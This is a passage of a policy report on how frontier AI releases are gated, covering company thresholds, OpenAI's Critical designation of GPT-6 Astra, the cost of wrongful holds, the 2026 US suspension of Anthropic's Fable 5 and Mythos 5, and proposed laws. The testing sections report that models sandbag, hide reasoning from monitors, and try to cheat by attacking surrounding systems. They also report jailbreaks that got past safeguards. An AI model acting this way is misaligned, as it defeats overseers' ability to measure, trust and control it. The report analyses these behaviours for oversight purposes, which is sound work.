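To judge how much a model helps with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools people had in 2021. For new weapons of these kinds, Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Because both baselines are fixed, small increases from one model to the next still add up at this step.

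A company can hold back a model that crosses none of its thresholds. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. That month it also amended its policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). Such discretion is useful against dangers that nobody listed in advance, but it leaves outsiders without a specific commitment they can hold the company to.

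Some developers also set an alert below the threshold. In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed such an alert for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the threshold within months. Google responded by speeding up work on safeguards. An alert works only if capabilities improve slowly enough between tests for the developer to act on it.

#### How far the thresholds reflect society's readiness

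None of the thresholds in the table directly measures how prepared society is, such as by the share of serious flaws that hospitals have repaired, but preparedness still matters indirectly. OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or that people would have no feasible way to remedy it. Whether people could remedy it depends partly on the defences they have built. The Critical cyber level also refers to well-protected systems, so if defenders strengthened those systems enough, the same model might fall below that level.

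Anthropic's stated aims go further. It wants its risk reports to explain whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. However, it cites the risk to the whole ecosystem mainly as a reason not to commit to holding models back alone. It also plans to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to biological threats, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to act on them before releasing a model.

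A framework can leave out the harms that depend most on society's readiness. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, partly because it thought many of the solutions were societal. Gradual disempowerment would also be hard to track under OpenAI's criteria, which require that testers be able to measure the danger.

#### The risk-acceptance step in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

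Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates how likely and how large the harm would be with its safeguards in place, and adds a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasoning and foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A panel could also record such conditions. For instance, its approval of Wren could lapse if someone published a reliable jailbreak, or if the hospitals fell behind on repairs.

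The code lets the company set its own risk tiers and decide what risk it will accept. OpenAI's two frameworks also use very different scales. The one it wrote to comply with the law covers the risk of a single incident killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

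In both frameworks, the final judgement is vaguer than the thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version for not stating how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which could mean reducing it to one in a hundred or one in a million.

### GPT-6 Astra at the gate

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The announcement was in line with the company's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot show otherwise.

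The threat model was that attackers might use Astra to break into well-protected systems, or that Astra might do so itself without permission. The second danger also existed inside the company, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the software flaws used in that test, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also found a way to give an ordinary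 account full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found more mixed results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the hardest level. One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical requires attacks on "many" well-protected systems but doesn't give a number, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions from these results.

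OpenAI then assessed the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would have to catch Astra's remaining 8.5%. In another test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

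OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. A wider programme for defenders was to follow.

#### What the threshold changed

Because of the classification, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated it more strictly, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it widely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, even on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

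It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The company linked its two-week pause in some training specifically to the attack.

The threshold did not stop Astra's general release or the training of its successors. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before it made the designation. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging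 Face* (2026), and had continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls.

OpenAI may have regarded those controls as the missing specification. But it worked out the standard for releasing a Critical model while preparing to release one, so outsiders could not check its decision against an existing rule. Its published reasons for the release are also about Astra and its safeguards, and include no figure for how many vulnerable systems defenders had repaired.

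### What mistakes cost

A release gate can let a dangerous model through or hold back a safe one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous to release. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and, wrongly, 20% of the safe ones. It catches 45 dangerous models and misses 5. It also flags 190 of the 950 safe models, so it flags 235 in total, of which only 19% are dangerous. Compared with releasing everything, holding all the flagged models pays only if

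45 × harm averted by each correct hold > 190 × cost of each wrongful hold

The harm averted must therefore exceed about 4.2 times the loss from a wrongful hold. These figures are invented, and the ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the harm would have to be 22 times the loss. If 20% were, it could be slightly less than the loss. The same test could therefore be a poor basis for holding back today's ordinary chatbots but a good one for the most capable models of the next few years.

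The panel can also change how suspicious a result must be before it holds a model. The middle cut-off in the table is the one just described. The last column shows which choice leads to the smallest total loss, assuming a hold prevents all of the harm.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models released | Safe models held | Cheapest when the harm, as a multiple of the cost of a wrongful hold, is |
|---|---|---|---|
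| Release everything | 50 | 0 | Below 1.9 |
| Lenient | 20 | 57 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| Middle | 5 | 190 | 8.9 to 71 |
| Strict | 1 | 475 | 71 to 475 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 950 | Above 475 |

The table shows why 4.2 is not enough to set the cut-off. If releasing a dangerous model does five times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the middle cut-off is better than releasing everything, but the lenient one is better still. Moving from the middle to the strict cut-off catches only four more dangerous models and holds back another 285 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous model is very severe.

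#### The benefits lost to delay

The cost of a wrongful hold depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a safe model would bring people $100 million more in benefits each month under general release than under limited access. If the panel holds 190 safe models for a month each, people lose $19 billion. Each correct hold must then prevent about $420 million in harm for the middle cut-off to beat releasing everything. If the holds last six months, each correct hold must prevent about $2.5 billion in harm.

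For an incident that costs $1 billion, the lower limit in OpenAI's legal framework, a hold of up to about ten weeks would be worthwhile by this standard, so a one-month hold would qualify but a six-month hold would not. For a harm of $100 billion, the ratio is 1,000 for a one-month hold, and even holding every model, in effect a compulsory waiting period, would be worthwhile.

These figures assume that the harm is irreversible. If a developer could withdraw a hosted model after only $100 million of a $1 billion loss, a hold would avert only that $100 million, too little to justify holding the model for even one month. If the harm were a theft of medical records, or if the developer had published the weights, withdrawing the model would do little to reduce the loss, so the full $1 billion would count toward the benefit of a hold. A hold also preserves the option value described earlier.

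However, holding back a model prevents less harm if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. If they could still do three-quarters of the damage with a rival's model, the total harm would have to be about 17 times the loss from a wrongful hold, rather than 4.2 times, to justify the hold.

A mistaken hold does less damage if it restricts only part of a model. OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions but let most customers use the rest. If such a restriction preserves 80% of a model's benefits, each wrongful hold loses only a fifth of what a complete hold would. The restriction is then justified if the harm averted is at least about 0.8 times the benefits lost in a complete hold.

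A second test can also reduce wrongful holds. Suppose experts examine the 235 flagged models and, as in the first test, identify 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly suspect 20% of the safe ones. They would hold about 40 dangerous models and 38 safe ones. Wrongful holds fall by 80%, but the number of dangerous models that get through rises from 5 to between 9 and 10. OpenAI uses a similar sequence, running automated tests first and investigating more closely where the results call for it. The improvement is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes, for instance because a model hides its abilities in both.

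### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The panel could release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or hold it unless the developer shows that it is safe. The costs of error suggest a compromise, in which the panel holds a model if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous and *r* is the harm a hold would avert, as a multiple of the cost of a wrongful hold. If *r* is 4.2, the panel should hold the model when the chance of danger exceeds 19%. If *r* is 100, it should do so at about 1%, so the developer would have to make it about 99% certain that the model was safe. A severe, irreversible harm therefore justifies asking the developer for more proof, but the panel does not need to demand certainty.

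Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, compare AI with food and medicines, where the law does not allow manufacturers to be the only judges of safety. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds, with margins for uncertainty. They object that Google alone decided how to define its cyber threshold, whether Gemini had crossed it and what to do next.

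#### Lessons from medicines

Several features of drug approval carry over well to AI models. The company that makes the product has the best information and earns the profit, so it makes sense for the company to produce the evidence. Drug trials start with a few volunteers and expand as evidence accumulates, much as staged access does. Regulators also keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

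In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell think that simply copying the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process for drugs would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and may spread from one person to another, and many actors share responsibility for how a system turns out. Developers can update a model every few weeks and customers can connect it to new tools, while a pill's ingredients stay the same. Carpenter and Ezell still expect that experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing could overcome some of these problems.

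The largest gap is that a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, but there is no second society to compare with the one that receives a model. If Larkfield gave Wren to 10,000 volunteers, it could learn how Wren affects them, but criminals would not volunteer, and their victims might never have used Wren. Releasing Wren in one country first would not solve this, because attackers there could target hospitals anywhere.

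A panel can still test each step leading to a harm separately. It can check whether Wren breaks into a hospital's software, count the hospitals that use that software, and run a drill to see how long they take to restore their records. Combining the results gives a reasoned estimate of the damage, which is weaker evidence than a trial. For a harm such as the slow loss of human influence, nobody yet knows which steps to test.

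Drug approval also has critics who think it demands too much. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the stricter American rules of 1962 had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and harmed consumers more than they helped them. Other researchers have disputed his estimate, but his concern applies to any system that requires approval before release. Officials can expect blame for approving a harmful product, while hardly anyone notices the benefits people miss when officials reject a good one. Requiring the panel to publish an estimate of the benefits lost through each delay would at least make that loss visible.

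#### Lessons from aircraft

Aircraft approval may be a closer comparison, because engineers assess the risk of a crash without crashing aircraft to measure it. They test the parts, analyse how the parts could fail together, and argue that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means no more than one in a billion flight hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar tool called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its new approach.

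This comparison fails in two ways. Engineers understand why a wing breaks far better than anyone understands why a language model misbehaves, so nobody can honestly claim a failure rate of one in a billion for a model. Models also face attackers who look for whatever the safety case left out, while the weather a wing must withstand isn't aimed at its weakest point.

Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer assesses its own products. The American regulator left much of the assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

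### The limits of testing in late 2026

The error rates in the example stay the same from one model to the next. In practice, tests become less informative as models improve.

Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer measure how much more the model can do. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, set only a lower bound on its ability. OpenAI has also dropped some of its prompt injection tests because recent models do too well on them, according to its system card. Replacing a test lets evaluators tell models apart again, but makes results harder to compare over time. New tests can also be small. If a model exploited 10 of 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar flaws would be about 27% to 73%, which could easily include a panel's threshold.

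A dangerous model that recognises a test could also hide its abilities. OpenAI reported at Astra's release that the model had underperformed when instructed to, without the company's monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention incriminating information in its written reasoning, one of the main things the monitors check. OpenAI had told Astra to evade detection in these experiments, so they show that it can hide its abilities, but not that it does so unprompted.

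Hidden abilities could badly weaken a gate without anyone noticing. In the example, suppose 10 of the 50 dangerous models hide their abilities so well that the test flags them only as often as it flags safe models. The test would then miss 12 dangerous models instead of 5, but the total number flagged would fall only from 235 to 228, so the panel would see almost no change. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that overcome deliberate underperformance or, failing that, a cautious estimate of the model's real ability. That estimate is hard to make if nobody can tell that the model is underperforming.

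Developers also have little time to decide. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, it corrected some health results in the system card because it had set up the tests wrongly. The correction did not concern cyber risk, but a similar mistake in a cyber test could have affected the decision. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It extended the maximum interval between rounds of evaluation from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing them.

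Even with more time, a panel would still need to use judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though the threshold did not require one. A panel could similarly require the stronger safeguards as soon as it can no longer confidently rule out the danger. This would guard against some dangers the panel would otherwise miss, but it would also hold back more safe models.

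OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A panel that approved Wren in March would have reason to test it again in June, with the newest tools and jailbreaks, and to narrow access if Wren had crossed the threshold. The panel could narrow access only if Larkfield still hosted the model, so a decision to publish the weights needs a much wider safety margin.

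## Who may refuse a release

Someone has to set and enforce that safety margin. The sixth premise of the case for gating is that society can trust someone with the power to refuse a release. The main candidates are developers, who have usually made the decision so far, and governments. In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market before it had published any rules for doing so.

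### Developers or a public authority

Most of the people a dangerous release would hurt are not the developer's customers. Suppose releasing Wren would earn Larkfield $50 million and bring its customers another $100 million in benefits, but there is a 1% chance that criminals would use it to do $30 billion of damage to hospitals. The expected damage is $300 million, twice the total benefit, so the release would be bad for society. But if Larkfield would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $30 million, and it can still expect to gain $20 million by releasing. A public authority has no revenue at stake and is supposed to count everyone's losses, though it may overlook people in other countries.

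Developers know their own models best, but governments know things that Larkfield doesn't, such as which foreign intelligence services want this ability and how well protected government systems are. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk. An authority with access to secret information is therefore better placed to decide, even if the developer supplies most of the evidence.

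A public authority is also easier to hold accountable than a company, at least in principle. Customers who dislike Larkfield's decisions can leave, and shareholders can replace its managers, but a patient whose hospital was attacked may be neither a customer nor a shareholder. Voters can remove a government and courts can overturn its decisions, though neither can do so effectively if officials keep their reasons secret.

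The strongest reason to leave the decision with developers is that governments can abuse their power. A company might release a model too early because it needs the money, but it can't stop its competitors from releasing theirs. A government with a general power to refuse releases could punish a company that criticised it, favour one that supported it, or keep a useful model for its own spies. This danger is more serious when the law puts few limits on the power, as it did in June 2026.

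### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the order had been delayed for weeks because administration officials disagreed about how restrictive and how mandatory its testing programme should be.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

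The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, so the government would see the model before staged access began. Several accounts incorrectly describe this as 30 days before public release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. It therefore provides a trigger and a source of evidence, but no power to refuse a release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies too free to release powerful models.

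The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could supply much of the evidence a release panel needs about society's readiness, but the order does not link it to any release decision.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the US government about the planned release of Fable several times and heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before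 the launch.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how its researchers had got round those safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

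The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person lived. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

#### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations. One official said that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the letter mentioned possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese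 access* connected the order to a suspected breach, but Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access to Mythos or how.

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A week after the order, however, Trump said Anthropic had behaved very responsibly and that he did not consider it a security threat (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)).

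In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said this kind of letter did not need their review.

#### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its lighter models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted,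 because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask.

If they are right, the jailbreak itself added almost no risk. Officials could answer that a gap in Fable's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in a weaker model's, because an attacker who widened it would gain access to much greater abilities. That concern is reasonable, but it requires evidence that someone could widen the gap. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a broad range of the model's cyber abilities, and the government published no evidence to the contrary.

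#### How long the suspension lasted

The order lasted 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), from 12 June until the Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says it lasted 19 days, which is correct only if both the first and the last day count. Fable's users regained access on 1 July, after 19 days without it. Some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, because a letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore it to those on an approved list (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

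During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government issued the order, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

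The reason given for lifting the order did not match the condition an official had set at the start. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He did not say that the government had finished strengthening its own systems. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the administration never explained what had made the model safe.

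Supporters of the order can reply that the government reversed it within three weeks, whereas nobody could have reversed a successful attack on a power grid. But like any argument for delay, this one holds only if officials use the time to learn or repair something.

#### Whether the order was lawful

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this rule covers the use of a hosted model. A user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. Export regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and they stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

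The rules exempt finished programs from this kind of control, even though someone can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code. This weakens an argument the government could make, that foreign users might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere. The essay concludes that the legal basis was new and uncertain, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged it.

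The order's breadth also caused diplomatic harm. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, and they lost access along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week before the order, the administration had told its security agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system they depended on.

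#### The charge of arbitrariness

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. But it calls the order the worst version of a licensing system, because the order followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after customers had started to rely on the model. Anthropic similarly supported a power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

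The suspicion of political motives arose because Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, including the Department of War. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order over a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. Nobody has shown that the government acted out of hostility, and its treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against that explanation. But the process has no published test, so the suspicion is hard to disprove even if every official acted in good faith.

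### The limited rollout of GPT-5.6

On 25 June Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

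OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios wrote that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want this arrangement in the long term. After more government testing, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to the public on 9 July.

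Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected the description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

That is hard to reconcile with what other officials said. One had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon may well treat such a request as an order. The government thus gained much of the influence that a licensing law would give it, without having to publish a test, give reasons or hear an appeal, as such a law could require.

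The rollout still did less damage than the Fable order. The restriction came before customers depended on the model, let some organisations use the model, and ended after two weeks. These are advantages of deciding before a release, and a lawful gate could have them too.

### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the order's voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but did not describe the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

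There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an enemy. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish which abilities trigger a review, how long the review lasts and what happens at the end, without revealing the test questions.

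De Mooy also criticises the choice of early users. About 100 organisations had access by August, with no published criteria for choosing them. Researchers and small firms therefore could not tell whether they qualified or what they would need to change.

Secrecy can also favour the largest developers. The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Only companies that have read the rules can plan their tests and launch dates around them. Others might spend a year on a model before finding out that the government wants to review it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

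Publishing the rules would remove this advantage but not the cost of complying with them. A $5 million review would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but half the annual revenue of one that earns $10 million. A gate could limit this problem by applying only to the most capable models or by paying for small developers' tests. Exempting small developers would be riskier, since a small company can publish dangerous weights as easily as a large one.

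### The White House accord

In September Trump asked the leading AI companies to regulate themselves under a voluntary accord. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. On 3 December they met his AI task force and agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should help to ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways.
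- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

These measures could help prevent another incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because they cover what models do inside a company. None of the milestones deals with whether to release a model. An auditor might warn the board about a release, but the milestones don't give the auditor or the government any power to refuse it.

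### Designs for a lawful gate

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, sets out several ways to give an agency power over dangerous models. Two bills in Congress, the American AI Security Act (described by MeriTalk) and the FRONTIER Act (described by Sexton), would create narrower powers, and the EU's AI Act already contains one.

| | Anthropic's framework | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
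|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missing reports, an inadequate outside evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | First release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change | A licensed auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk | A breach of the act or a serious systemic risk |
| Decider | An agency, or a court at its request | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The commerce secretary | The European Commission |
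| Time limit | No fixed review before release | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | No fixed review before release, but auditors must report a danger within 72 hours | No fixed review before release |
| If nobody decides | The developer can release | The developer can release | The developer can release | The developer can release |
| Remedy | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on a released model | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment | An emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, even during development | Required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
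| Appeal | Fast-track review by a court | MeriTalk mentions none | Sexton mentions none | EU courts |
| Status | A company's proposal | Introduced 10 November 2026 and sent to House committees | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In force, with enforcement powers over these models due from August 2026 |

If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

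Only the American AI Security Act would require a government review before every covered release. The other three would let a public body act against a model once someone had found a problem, whether before or after its release. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act because neither the auditors nor the government would have to decide in advance whether a model should be released.

#### Limits on the agency's power

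Anthropic proposes the most detailed protections against abuse by the agency. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. Under another, the agency would have to ask a court to impose any remedy, though temporary measures could take effect immediately if a catastrophe were imminent. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

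These rules would have made the Fable order much harder to issue. The government would have needed a qualified evaluator's finding that Fable posed a significant catastrophic risk, or proof that Anthropic had failed to complete its reports or evaluations. It would also have had to explain why it was not acting against equally capable models.

The same limits could leave the agency unable to stop a dangerous release if the outside evaluator overlooks the danger, because the agency cannot use its own judgement. Developers would also have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

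Its definition of a covered developer leaves another gap. The rules would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare start-ups the expense of complying, but a small company could publish the weights of a highly capable model without coming under the rules. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

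#### When the reviewer misses the deadline

All four designs let the developer release the model if nobody decides, whereas Wren stays restricted under Larkfield's panel. De Mooy also prefers release by default, and would make officials cite a specific legal authority to keep a model restricted for longer.

Suppose the NSA receives 12 covered models a year and can finish only 9 reviews on time. Under the American AI Security Act, developers could release the other 3 without a completed review, and the public would have no warning. Under the rule for Wren, those 3 would stay restricted even if all of them were safe, which would give their developers good reason to sue.

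One compromise would make the default depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could offer a hosted model to a wider group of vetted users, but would still need approval before selling it to everyone or publishing the weights. Inaction would cost the developer some revenue without subjecting the public to an irreversible release.

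None of the four designs requires whoever decides on a release to measure how ready society is for it. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA examine a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, along with the developer's deployment plans. The NSA could consider the state of hospitals' defences in its recommendations, but lawmakers who want this evidence would do better to require it, perhaps from the clearinghouse that the June order created.

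### Disclosure instead of permission

Several American states have chosen to require information about frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on their new models and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the law as a response to a shortage of evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions while it collects evidence and develops the means to check their claims.

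New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. The version the legislature first passed also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition.

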